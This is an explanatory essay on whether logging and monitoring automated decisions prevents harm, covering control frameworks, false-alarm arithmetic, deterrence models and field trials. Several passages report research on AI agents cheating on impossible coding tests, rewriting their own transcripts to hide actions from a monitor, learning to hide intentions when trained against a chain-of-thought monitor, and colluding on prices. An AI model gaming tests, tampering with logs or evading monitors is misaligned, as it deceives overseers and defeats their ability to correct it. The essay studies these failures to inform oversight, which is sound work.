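# Does logging and monitoring automated decisions reduce the risk of harm?

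## What logging, monitoring and control mean

Logging means storing a record, called a log, of what a computer system received, decided and did, and when. Monitoring means people or other software reading these logs, or watching live activity, to find problems. An automated decision is any choice or action that software makes or carries out without a person approving that instance first. Logging and monitoring matter more as organisations automate choices that staff used to make. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) name welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment as fields where this already happens. Organisations often respond to worries about harm from automated decisions by saying they log and monitor every one. How reassuring this is depends on several activities that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech.

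### A lender and its software

In an invented example, a lender receives 2,000 loan applications a day and lets software approve or refuse them. One Monday the lender redesigns its application form and makes the question about how long applicants have held their current job optional. About 100 applicants a day now skip it. The software treats the blank as zero months, so it refuses 60 people a day whom it would have approved the week before.

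First, the software records each application's answers, score, outcome and time, along with the version of the scoring rule. This log is complete, but 60 people a day are still wrongly refused.

Measuring means calculating numbers from the records. The lender's dashboard shows the average decision time, the cost per application and the approval rate, which has fallen from 60% to 57%. A manager might attribute the fall to a bad week. Organisations often measure output, speed, cost or use, and software that measures or improves these is productivity tooling. It is easy to confuse with a search for harm because both can use the same records.

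Monitoring begins when a person or program checks the records for problems. Suppose two employees read 40 of each day's decisions. The lender logs 100% of its decisions, but its coverage, the share it both records and examines, is 2%. On average, about one of the day's 60 wrong refusals is among the 40 they read. The lender could also install a program that compares refusal rates between groups of applicants and sends an alert when something looks wrong. Some alerts will be false alarms about harmless decisions, and checking them takes up the same employees' time.

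A control is a measure that lowers the probability or the size of a harm. For example, the lender could bar its software from refusing incomplete applications and send them to a loan officer instead. O'Reilly's *Understanding the Goals of Controls*, a chapter from a security exam guide, distinguishes preventive controls, which are meant to keep a loss from happening, from detective controls, which reveal that something has gone wrong, and corrective controls, which try to undo the damage. The bar on refusing incomplete applications is preventive, the alert about unusual refusal rates is detective, and reopening the refused applications is corrective.

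The same terms apply to an AI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent that fetched an applicant's bank statements, emailed the employer and then decided on the loan would leave a much longer record than a scoring rule does, so the lender would have more to read for each decision. A transcript is the full record of one run, with its inputs, tool calls and outputs. It may include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Some steps, such as the email to the employer, are hard to undo by the time anyone reads the transcript.

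### From a record to a prevented harm

Five things have to happen between a log entry and an applicant who gets her loan after all:

1. The software records the decision in enough detail to show the fault.
2. A person or a monitoring program examines that record.
3. The examiner recognises the decision as harmful.
4. The finding reaches someone with the authority to change the outcome.
5. That person stops the harm in time.

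If any step fails, the applicant is no better off. In the lender's case the third step is difficult because the log shows an applicant with zero months in her job and a refusal, which are consistent with each other. To see the error, a reviewer would have to know about the new form or telephone the applicant. The fourth step can also fail without anyone noticing if the reviewers report to the team that maintains the software and nobody on that team can reopen a loan file.

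The fifth step depends on the response delay, the time from a harmful decision to the moment a person or system stops its effects. Suppose a reviewer spots the fault at the end of the ninth day and the lender corrects it that evening. By then the software has wrongly refused 540 people. Some of them can take the loan nine days late, but an applicant whose seller would hold the house for only a week has lost it.

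Interrupting a harm in this way is the most demanding use of a record, because all five steps have to work while the harm is still reversible. A record could also deter people from causing harm. A loan officer who can override the software may hesitate to favour a friend if she knows her name will be in the log. Nobody has to read the entry, as long as she expects that somebody might. But a record deters only people who would mind being found out, and the software's rule that treats a blank as a zero runs the same way whether or not the lender logs it.

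The lender can also learn from the record and correct the form, which spares later applicants the same fault but does nothing for the 540 people already affected. The log identifies those people, so the lender can compensate them by offering each the loan or some money. This reduces their loss but not the number of wrong decisions. Delay weakens both uses of the log far less than it weakens interruption. An organisation that calls its logs a protection could mean any of these four mechanisms, and evidence for one is weak support for the others.

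### Is a log a control?

Specialists disagree about whether keeping a log counts as a control in its own right. Official catalogues support the view that it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the list of safeguards that US federal information systems must draw on, and one of its families of controls is "Audit and Accountability". The *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services, counts 56 of the catalogue's 1,014 active controls and enhancements in this family.

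MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, goes a little further and lists "AI Telemetry Logging" as a mitigation in MITRE ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. This is a strong claim for record-keeping, since MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes mitigations as things that can be used to prevent an attack technique from succeeding. MITRE advises organisations to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. It recommends this because monitoring the logs can help to detect threats and mitigate their impact, and because logging can discourage attackers who want to remain undetected.

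Another practical argument for this side is that prevention sometimes fails. AWS's *Detective controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a customer who has blocked public access to stored files. An intruder who logs in as an administrator can get around the block. The remaining protection is a control that detects the newly public files and notifies the customer, so AWS calls detective controls a second line of defence.

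The opposing view is that a log is only evidence until somebody acts on it, and the catalogues give this view a good deal of support. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current text of the NIST family. One entry requires organisations to choose which events to log and explain why the choice is adequate "to support after-the-fact investigations of incidents". Another requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. A separate entry covers reviewing the records for unusual activity and reporting the findings to named people. The family covers little beyond that, because NIST puts incident response in a separate family. In the lender example, the audit entries cover the first two steps fully, the third in part and the fourth as far as a report, while other controls cover the fifth.

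One entry is an exception because it requires the system to shut down, or run with limited functions, when logging fails and no alternative log exists. Adopting it prevents unrecorded decisions, but it does not stop harmful decisions that are recorded. FedRAMP does not include this entry in any of its baselines, the sets of controls it expects of cloud services.

A log can meet NIST's definition of an effective control and still protect nobody. NIST considers a control effective to the extent that the organisation has implemented it correctly, it operates as intended, and it produces the desired outcome with respect to the designated security and privacy requirements. If the requirement is that investigators can reconstruct events, the lender's log is fully effective even on the day the lender wrongly refuses loans to 60 people. NIST also defines security controls mainly by the protection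 of systems and their information, and a loan refusal by software that ran exactly as designed is a different kind of harm.

Other frameworks show the same pattern. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists logging with kill switches, sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), rate limits and human approval as mechanisms for overseeing AI agents. Its logging controls are real-time monitoring, monitoring with performance indicators, and a trace from context to output, so two of the three involve watching the system as well as storing records. NIST (2026) proposes event logging and the review of audit records as separate items in a draft outline of controls for predictive AI. One of the two uses the outline considers is software that screens job applicants' CVs, which closely resembles the lender's system.

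The division of controls into preventive, detective and corrective also supports a distinction between keeping logs and monitoring them. Packt's *Audit Planning*, a textbook chapter, lists log monitoring as a detective control but does not list log keeping. SUNY New Paltz's *Preventative and Detective Controls*, a university's guide for its staff, defines detective controls as designed to find errors that have already occurred "and to assure their prompt correction". By that definition, a lender that finds wrong refusals but doesn't correct them has only part of a detective control. The guide adds that preventive controls take a major effort to design but little ongoing investment, while detective controls are a continuous and often costly expense. For logs, much of that expense comes from reading them, so an organisation short of money has a reason to keep the logs but cut the staff who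 read them.

A control's class can depend on when it runs. Datamation, a trade publication, argues that monitoring is preventive whenever someone uses it to prevent an incident, and this seems right. The lender's program prevents harm if it compares refusals before the letters go out and holds back the suspicious ones, but it can only detect harm if it runs the same comparison the next morning.

NIST makes a similar distinction in its voluntary guidance on AI. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework that the agency is now revising, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, summarises "measure" as assessing and quantifying risks and "manage" as taking steps to mitigate them. Monitoring a system's behaviour in production comes under "measure". The means to disengage or deactivate a system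 that behaves inconsistently with its intended use come under "manage", along with appeal, override, incident response and recovery. The two functions overlap somewhat, since plans for monitoring after deployment also appear under "manage". Still, under NIST's scheme, an organisation that has only measured its risks has gathered information for a decision about them but has not yet made that decision.

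The sources disagree less than they seem to, because few of them claim that storing logs prevents harm by itself. The main exception is deterrence, where knowing that a log exists might be enough. For other uses, keeping a log is best understood as one part of a detective control. The log still has to be read, and a corrective control is then needed to fix any problem found.

### Records of the whole decision process

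Cobbe, Lee and Singh, of the University of Cambridge, argue that organisations record too little of how automated decisions are made. They propose "reviewability", which means keeping records at every stage of an automated decision so that an outsider can assess both individual decisions and the process behind them. Their definition of automated decision-making is wider than the one above because it includes cases where a person decides on the basis of a system's output.

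The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. Judges there generally examine how a decision was made, not whether the outcome was right. They check whether the decision-maker weighed all the relevant information, ignored what was irrelevant, and relied on accurate facts. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a reviewer could examine much of this in an automated system without understanding how the model works, by looking at the factors its designers chose, the training data, the data entered for the case and the output. They propose borrowing this method, not holding private firms to public-law standards.

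They divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. The table lists some of the records they suggest and what each stage would contribute in the invented lender's case.

| Stage | Records that Cobbe and colleagues suggest | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Aims and justification, impact assessments, supplier contracts | Why the lender automated loans and which errors it foresaw |
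| Model building | Origin of the data, treatment of missing values, test results | The choice to count a blank as zero |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, software versions, staff procedures, follow-up actions | The refusals, the date of the new form, the letters |
| Investigation | Audits, findings, remedies, disclosures | The reviewer's report and the reopened applications |

The fault is in the second row. A reviewer with only the decision log would see a run of applicants who had apparently just started new jobs, and might conclude that the lender was attracting riskier customers. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. They also insist that organisations record what actually happened during use, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

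Recording everything needs vast storage and can leave reviewers with more material than they can sift, so problems stay hidden. It also creates a new risk of harm, because the stored personal data could leak or attract surveillance. The paper's advice is to ask who is likely to need an account of the decision, and then keep records that are relevant to those people, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. A regulator, a court, a refused applicant and an engineer tracing a software fault will all need different information.

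The paper makes a good case that reviewable systems help people find causes, and so help with learning and compensation. The case bears less directly on interruption, because much of the review it describes takes place after the decision and outsiders may have to start it. In one example, regulators investigated the Apple Card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. The paper argues from law and earlier scholarship, and does not measure whether organisations with reviewable systems harm fewer people. It notes that regulation increasingly supports record-keeping, but concedes that even useful transparency "will only go so far without substantive accountability and control mechanisms". In the paper, accountability requires a body that can understand the account it receives and impose consequences, such as a legal remedy or an order to correct the process.

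## Theory: the conditions under which a record reduces harm

How much harm a record prevents depends on how often each step between the log entry and the correction succeeds. A simple model multiplies the steps together:

share of harm averted = coverage × probability of detection × probability of a response in time × effectiveness of the response

The probability of detection is the chance that whoever examines a harmful decision recognises it as harmful. The probability of a response in time is the chance that someone with the authority to act does so while it can still help. Effectiveness is the share of the harm that the action removes.

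Suppose a hypothetical organisation examines 95% of its decisions, recognises 80% of the harmful ones among them, responds in time to half of those, and then removes 90% of the harm. Although every rate is at least 50%, monitoring averts only about 34% of the harm (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.342).

Perfect logging changes only the first factor. If the organisation recorded and examined every decision, the share of harm averted would rise from 34% to 36%. If it kept coverage the same but responded in time to 80% of its findings instead of 50%, the share would rise to 55%. Better logging may not improve coverage, because somebody still has to read the extra records. The lender in the earlier example logs everything but examines only 2%, so its reviewers could avert at most 2% of the harm by correcting the individual decisions they read. They can avert more only when one bad decision leads them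 to a fault that affects many others.

The formula is accurate only if each factor describes the cases that got through the earlier steps and larger harms are given more weight. Suppose nine decisions cause £100 of harm each and a tenth causes £9,100. A reviewer who catches only the nine small ones has detected 90% of the harmful decisions but 9% of the harm.

Detection is also limited by the evidence the record contains. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in a simulated market where AI agents set prices for competing firms. The researchers could steer the agents' chain of thought towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model that read the reasoning could not tell from its meaning which way they had steered it. The paper also notes that high prices can have innocent causes, so an investigator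 with a complete log of the reasoning and prices could still be unable to show collusion.

### How delay changes the result

The probability that a response comes in time depends on the type of harm as well as on the staff. When harm accumulates, even a slow response prevents some of it. The lender wrongly refuses 60 people a day. If nobody looked for the fault, it might continue for 90 days, until a quarterly check, and cause 5,400 wrong refusals. Correcting it after nine days would prevent 4,860 of them, or 90%, and correcting it after 45 days would prevent half.

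Other harm happens all at once. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a customer's files, a reviewer cannot recover them by reading the transcript, whether nine minutes or nine days later. The review may help the next customer, but it averts none of the harm to this one unless the deletion is held until a check is complete.

*Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on checking compliance with formal agreements, defines the "critical time" as the longest delay that still meets an agreement's aims. An organisation could set a critical time for each kind of decision and compare it with the time its reviewers take. Fuel depots already do something similar. The UK report *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a tank 20 metres tall that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. It allows five minutes between the high-level alarm and a complete stop,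 during which the fuel rises by 0.2 metres. An automatic trip closer to the top needs two more minutes, or 0.08 metres. Engineers work back from these delays and set the alarm 0.28 metres below the top. A bank could apply the same reasoning by holding large transfers for as long as its reviewers need.

Warning signs give reviewers a head start only if they appear early enough. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) looked for such signs in AI coding agents by giving them programming tasks with tests that no correct program could pass, so any pass was a cheat. In 55 cheating runs, the median cheat came at the model's fourth turn, and in 16 of them the agent wrote the cheat into its first attempt, before it had run any test. A series of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. On these short tasks, an alert triggered by repeated failure would have been little use.

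### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose software makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitoring program flags 95% of the harmful decisions and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful decisions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are for harmful decisions. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 84 hours to review, a full day's work for ten or eleven people.

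A more sensitive program would hardly help. If it flagged all ten harmful decisions, the real share of alerts would still be just under 1%. To make half the alerts real, the organisation would have to cut false alarms to about one in every 100,000 harmless decisions. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* finds the same problem in software that looks for computer intrusions. Under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits the software's performance. The fallacy is to ignore how rare intrusions are. In the example, less than 1% of alerts point to a harmful decision, even though each harmful decision has a 95% chance of causing an alert.

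False alarms lower the other factors in the model too. If the organisation can pay for only 20 hours of review a day, its staff read 240 of the 1,010 alerts. Unless they can tell which to open first, they will find about two of the ten harmful decisions, and the share of harm detected will fall from 95% to 23%.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how acting on every signal wastes resources because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them. Waiting for more evidence can make an alert more trustworthy but delays the response, so it suits harm that builds up slowly better than irreversible acts.

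Review is more practical if a second program screens the alerts. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, reviewers see about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them real, and need about an hour and a half. But the second program must make different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless transactions, the second will let through far more than 1% of the false alerts.

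### How process safety values an alarm

Engineers use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to judge how much an alarm reduces the risk of explosions and leaks at industrial plants. They estimate how often a dangerous event will start and multiply that by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of an operator who performs a task once a week and makes a particular error one time in a hundred, or about 0.52 times a year. If an alarm that fails one time in ten protects against the error, the expected number of accidents falls to 0.052 a year, or about one every 19 years. A second safeguard with the same failure probability would reduce that to about one every 190 years, provided the two fail independently.

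Safety analyses usually assume that an alarm with a human response fails one time in ten. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* treats this as one "credit" in the analysis. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes a probability of 0.1 that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. It accepts that 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The fuel storage report sets a minimum of 0.1 for an ordinary alarm, however reliable its parts are.

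An alarm gets even this credit only under strict conditions. The fuel storage report divides an alarm into a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, an operator, and the equipment that makes the situation safe, such as a valve. All four must be separate from whatever caused the problem and from the other safeguards. The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes "the point of no return". The report advises caution about giving any credit where the operator may need to consult a supervisor first. If any part is missing or shared, the report says it is simplest to claim no risk reduction.

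Most logging arrangements would have difficulty meeting these conditions. The lender has records and two reviewers, but nobody who can reopen a loan file in time, so its chain has no equivalent of the valve. A monitoring program that uses the same faulty field as the scoring software also gets zero for the applicant's months in her job, so it has no independent sensor for detecting the error.

An AI agent that can edit its own transcript creates a similar dependence. In a demonstration with scripted agents, Ghosh showed that rewriting the transcript on the agent's machine hid two actions from a simple program that checked it, while a signed record outside the agent's reach still contained them. This proves that the weakness exists, but not that it is common. When Ghosh gave a real model the same opportunity in 40 runs, it never altered the transcript.

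Process safety specialists disagree about how far to rely on people. *LOPA and Human Factors*, a paper by the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, says some companies give human responses no credit as safeguards, partly because error rates are hard to estimate and measure. It requires every protection layer to be independent, capable of doing the job, maintained and proven to achieve the claimed failure probability, with periodic audits of each requirement. In later guidance, Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues that people can be a great safeguard because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

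The figure of 0.1 is not suitable for automated decisions, though. A plant alarm monitors a known quantity with a known limit, and operators can practise the response, whereas a reviewer of loan refusals or agent transcripts often has to work out what kind of harm to look for. Until an organisation has measured its own failure rate, LOPA is more useful to it as a list of conditions than as a source of numbers.

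HSE's guidance also treats logging as suitable for problems that can wait. It recommends against sounding an alarm for matters that don't deserve an operator's attention, and suggests logging some of them instead. It adds that a plant may then need a system for assessing the logged events, so that maintenance staff intervene in time.

### Deterrence and what it requires

The model so far takes the number of harmful decisions as given. Deterrence could reduce that number, and the standard economic account of it comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes to that person, is higher than that of other ways to use the same time and resources. If Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment in money terms, the expected utility is

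p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into how much the person values it. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the offence pays when Y is greater than p × f.

Suppose a loan officer could earn £500 by approving a friend's bad application, and would lose £20,000 in future pay if her employer found out. With a 2% chance of discovery, the expected loss is £400 and the favour is worth doing. At 5% the expected loss is £1,000 and it isn't. The break-even point is 2.5%, so an employer can deter her by checking only a small share of the files, even though checking so few would directly stop very little harm. She responds to the chance of discovery she expects, which depends on the reader recognising the favour and the employer acting on it. The log no longer deters her if she learns that nobody reads it.

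Becker's model also helps explain why an organisation might prefer more checking to harsher penalties. He reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this is true only if offenders like risk. He also counts the cost of catching offenders, so raising the probability of conviction as far as possible is not the best policy.

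In Becker's account, the loan officer faces fixed odds of being caught. An inspection game adds an inspector who reacts to what the officer is likely to do. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces this branch of game theory to work on arms control in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and an opponent who can see when each inspection happens.

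In the simplest case, an auditor can visit the lender on Monday or Tuesday but not both, and the loan officer wants to approve one improper loan. If the auditor always came on the same day, she would approve the loan on the other, so he has to choose at random. If the penalty equals her gain from the loan, von Stengel's formula gives a one-in-three chance of a Monday visit. Her expected gain is then a third of what the loan is worth to her, whether she acts on Monday or waits and acts on Tuesday only if the auditor has already visited. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the chance of a Monday visit falls to one in eleven and her expected gain falls to an eleventh of the loan's worth to her.

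The auditor does even better if he can commit to the random schedule in advance. Von Stengel finds that the officer then acts legally as long as at least one inspection remains. Avenhaus and colleagues use the term "leadership" for this arrangement, in which the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it. This is an argument for employers to tell staff how often they check files, but not which files they will check.

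In von Stengel's game, the inspector can discover a violation only in the period when he inspects. A log removes that limit because an auditor who arrives on Tuesday can read Monday's entries, so the officer can no longer escape detection by waiting until no one is inspecting. This is a good theoretical reason to record everything even if staff can read only a sample, provided that the entries would reveal the violation and that delayed punishment still deters.

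But deterrence only works on someone who believes that others may read the record, would lose something if they did, and can choose to behave differently. The lender's scoring software meets none of these conditions. In Becker's terms, its f is zero, so raising p from 0 to 1 does not change its behavior. The record could still deter the people behind the software. A manager who knows the log will show who decided to count blanks as zeros may think harder about that decision.

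AI agents are a less clear case because they can act differently when their instructions mention a record. Ghosh tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 of the impossible programming tasks, adding one sentence to the instructions each time.

| Added sentence | Tasks with a cheat, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
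| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The model's honest passes on solvable versions of the tasks barely changed. The most effective sentence only stated the rule and mentioned no observer, so although the result looks like deterrence, the sentences about review and recording may have worked by reminding the model of that rule. Ghosh says the data cannot distinguish this explanation from an expectation of being caught.

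Another test provides some evidence against deterrence. Ghosh gave the model an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. A person who cheats less for fear of being caught would be tempted to use it. The model cheated on four of the 60 tasks but never used the tool to write the cheat. However, the test could have missed a smaller shift, and Ghosh measured deterrence on only one model and one kind of task. Ghosh also created the signing tool used in the study. The paper warns that the effect may not survive further training.

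Stating the rule doesn't always work either. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, pricing agents running on DeepSeek-R1 still tended to collude when instructed not to. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it unwise to rely on a notice or an instruction without testing it in the system concerned.

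### How records can add risk

Knowing that someone will check can also make people less careful. The fuel storage report warns that a person who expects a check may rely on the checker to find and correct errors. This false reassurance can exist alongside deterrence. A loan officer who expects a review may stop doing favours for friends because she doesn't want to be found out, and also stop double-checking incomplete forms because she is happy for someone else to catch her mistakes.

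In the model, extra carelessness can cancel the benefit of monitoring. If monitoring averts 34% of the harm, harmful decisions would have to increase by about 52% before the organisation was worse off than with no monitoring. If it averts only 2%, an increase of just over 2% is enough. Weak monitoring is therefore the most likely to do net harm, especially if people believe it is strong.

Managers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose a human approval step prevents 60% of the harm from a class of loans, and the lender removes it because software now monitors every decision. If the monitoring prevents 34%, the remaining harm rises from 40% to 66% of what it would be with no safeguard. The lender may also let the software handle larger loans because the logs make this feel safe. Under a sensible rule in the fuel storage report, an organisation should explain in writing how a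 checker would succeed where the first person failed, and claim no reduction in risk if it can't.

Organisations also put pressure on staff to improve the figures that records produce. A measure tends to stop being a good guide once people treat it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. If the lender rewards its monitoring team for having fewer open alerts, the team's easiest option is to raise the threshold at which the program sends them. The dashboard then shows fewer problems, even though as many applicants as before lose their loans.

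In the false-alarm example, about 1,000 of the 1,010 daily alerts are false. A reviewer who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 99% of the time and finishes in minutes, so she would score very well on accuracy and speed while averting no harm. An organisation can guard against this by planting known harmful cases among the alerts and counting how many its reviewers find, although that measure would become unreliable too if staff learned to recognise the planted cases.

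The same pressure can affect AI models in training, where a developer repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on some measure. Ghosh cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that monitoring the chain of thought models write during programming tasks caught far more cheating than monitoring only their actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained a model too hard against the monitor, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. A developer who tracked only the number of alerts would have seen it fall and might have concluded that the model had become more honest.

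## Experiments on people whose actions are recorded

Becker's model and the inspection games predict that a record changes people's behaviour only if they expect somebody to read it and act on it. The cleanest test would be to record everyone but act on only some of the records. Two field trials, one with commercial drivers and one with hospital staff, come close to this design.

### Drivers on camera

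*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) studied 315 vehicles at 20 sites belonging to two US companies, one that services oil and gas operations and one that delivers goods to convenience stores. Every vehicle had a camera unit that filmed the driver and the road, and saved a 30-second clip when it sensed a sudden movement such as hard braking.

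The trial ran from April 2012 to July 2014 and had three groups of sites. At the control sites the cameras recorded, but drivers got no individual feedback and supervisors had no online access to the clips. Drivers in the other two groups got two kinds of feedback, in opposite orders. For one period, a light in the cab flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. For another, drivers had the light and also watched clips of their own risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them. All feedback to individual drivers then stopped for a final period.

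To measure the effect, the researchers randomly selected one clip per vehicle per day, and the camera vendor's staff scored it for severity. The table gives the share of the 59,718 usable clips that showed seriously risky driving, such as texting or running a stop sign.

| Period | Sites with feedback | Sites with recording only |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights only, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% (average of both feedback periods) |
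| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% (same average) |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The paper compares how the odds of a risky clip (the number of risky clips divided by the number of others) changed with feedback and with recording alone. A ratio below 1 means the odds fell further with feedback. For lights and coaching the ratio is 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.33 to 0.82. For lights alone it is 0.86 (0.51 to 1.43), so the trial did not show a clear difference between lights alone and recording alone. Coaching with lights also did better than lights alone.

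The direction of the coaching effect is more certain than its size. The paper's pooled counts give a ratio of about 0.72, because the odds fell by 46% under coaching and by 24% at the recording-only sites. The statistical model allows for repeated clips from the same vehicle and the pooled counts don't, but the gap between the two estimates is still wide. In a summary, NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute that ran the study, credits lights and coaching with a 43% reduction. That figure matches the raw fall from 10.5% to 6.0%, which doesn't adjust for the 22% fall at the sites without feedback.

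The trial has other limits. The researchers assigned the oil and gas sites at random but not the seven delivery sites. Every site, including the controls, displayed a weekly graph of the whole group's safe miles, so the control drivers received a little feedback as well as being recorded. Because every site had cameras, nobody can tell whether recording caused the improvement at the control sites. The researchers measured risky driving, not crashes, and NIOSH lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often crash more often.

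After feedback ended, the coaching effect lasted for risky driving overall but not for seat belt use. During coaching, the share of clips with someone unbelted fell from 21% to 14% in the coached group and rose from 31% to 40% at the control sites. Once feedback stopped, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

Supervisors coached 88% of the drivers who had at least one serious clip during the coaching period, a high response rate by the standards of the model in the previous section. How soon they coach may matter too. *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2022), a report on a Virginia Tech study, says that coaching worked better within a week of the event.

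Bell and colleagues also had to guard against drivers learning what triggered the cameras. The vendor normally adjusts the sensors over time because drivers begin to "drive softer" and trigger fewer recordings, though they may keep using their phones. The number of recordings would then fall faster than the risk. For the trial, the researchers kept a second set of triggers at a fixed, more sensitive level. They also cite an earlier study of ambulance crews in which drivers may have fooled a seat-belt sensor by fastening the belt behind their backs.

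### A warning the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a simpler trial that varied the response to recorded actions. It took place at a large academic medical centre whose software monitored access to patients' electronic records. Between January and July 2018, the software flagged 444 employees who had, without permission, opened the records of patients they were not treating.

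Of these, 219 received an email on the night of the access. It said that the hospital had identified the access, knew of no work-related purpose for it, and regarded unauthorised access as a violation of privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined no one until the trial was over, so that disciplinary action would not affect the comparison.

Only four of the warned employees (2%) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 unwarned employees (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, and in 313 of them the employee went back to the same patient's record. The hospital had logged and detected the first violation in both groups, so logging and detection cannot explain the difference.

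The result is striking, but it comes from a short paper about a single hospital. The paper describes the trial as "nonrandomized" but also describes the recipients as "randomly selected", and it does not compare the two groups' jobs or earlier behaviour. The methods section includes a sentence about Medicaid costs at non-profit and for-profit hospitals that seems to belong to a different article. The main percentages do match the counts. The finding has some commercial value to one author, Culbertson, who worked at Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals.

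The trial also counted only violations that the software could detect. A warned employee who asked a colleague to look up the same patient might not have appeared in the results. The email both stated a rule and told employees they were being monitored, so it may have worked as a reminder, a threat, or both.

### Police body cameras

Trials of police cameras test whether recording people changes their behaviour at all. According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, the most commonly cited early study, a 2012 experiment in Rialto, suggested that cameras have a calming effect.

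A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no such effect. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them, then followed both groups for at least seven months. Most officers kept to their assignment. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 for the others.

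The researchers' best estimate is that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers. The standard error, which measures how far chance could move the estimate, was 87. The data are therefore compatible with a range from about 97 fewer uses of force to 245 more. They also estimate 57 more complaints, with a standard error of 41. Neither estimate is statistically different from zero, and the effects were small and statistically insignificant in all seven police districts.

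Yokum and colleagues consider several reasons why the study might have missed a real effect. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras could have influenced both groups, but neither group's record changed when the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might already have had the same influence as the officers' cameras, but the researchers found no effect at night either, when fewer people are filming. Officers reported their own uses of force, so cameras could also have led them to use force less often but report a larger share of incidents. The researchers can't rule this out, though they doubt that it concealed a large effect.

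Other trials have had positive results, so a review of many studies is a better guide than the Washington trial alone. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*. On average, cameras reduced complaints by 16.6% (confidence interval 0.7% to 30.0%). They reduced the use of force by an average of 6.8%, but the confidence interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. The fall in complaints is hard to interpret, because officers may have behaved better or people may have complained less about the same behaviour.

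Results also varied widely between places. An earlier analysis of ten trials, *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, found no average effect on force but more assaults on the officers who wore cameras. In Lum and colleagues' larger set of studies, the estimated increase in assaults was uncertain enough to be compatible with no change. *Body-worn Cameras*, from the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions list of evaluated programmes, rates a Turkish scheme "Promising" but an Australian one "Negative Effects" for both force and complaints.

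Lum and colleagues suggest that cameras may reduce force more when a police department leaves officers little choice about when to record. This is plausible, since officers who choose when to record can leave events out of the log. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Washington required officers to record a long list of events and they largely complied.

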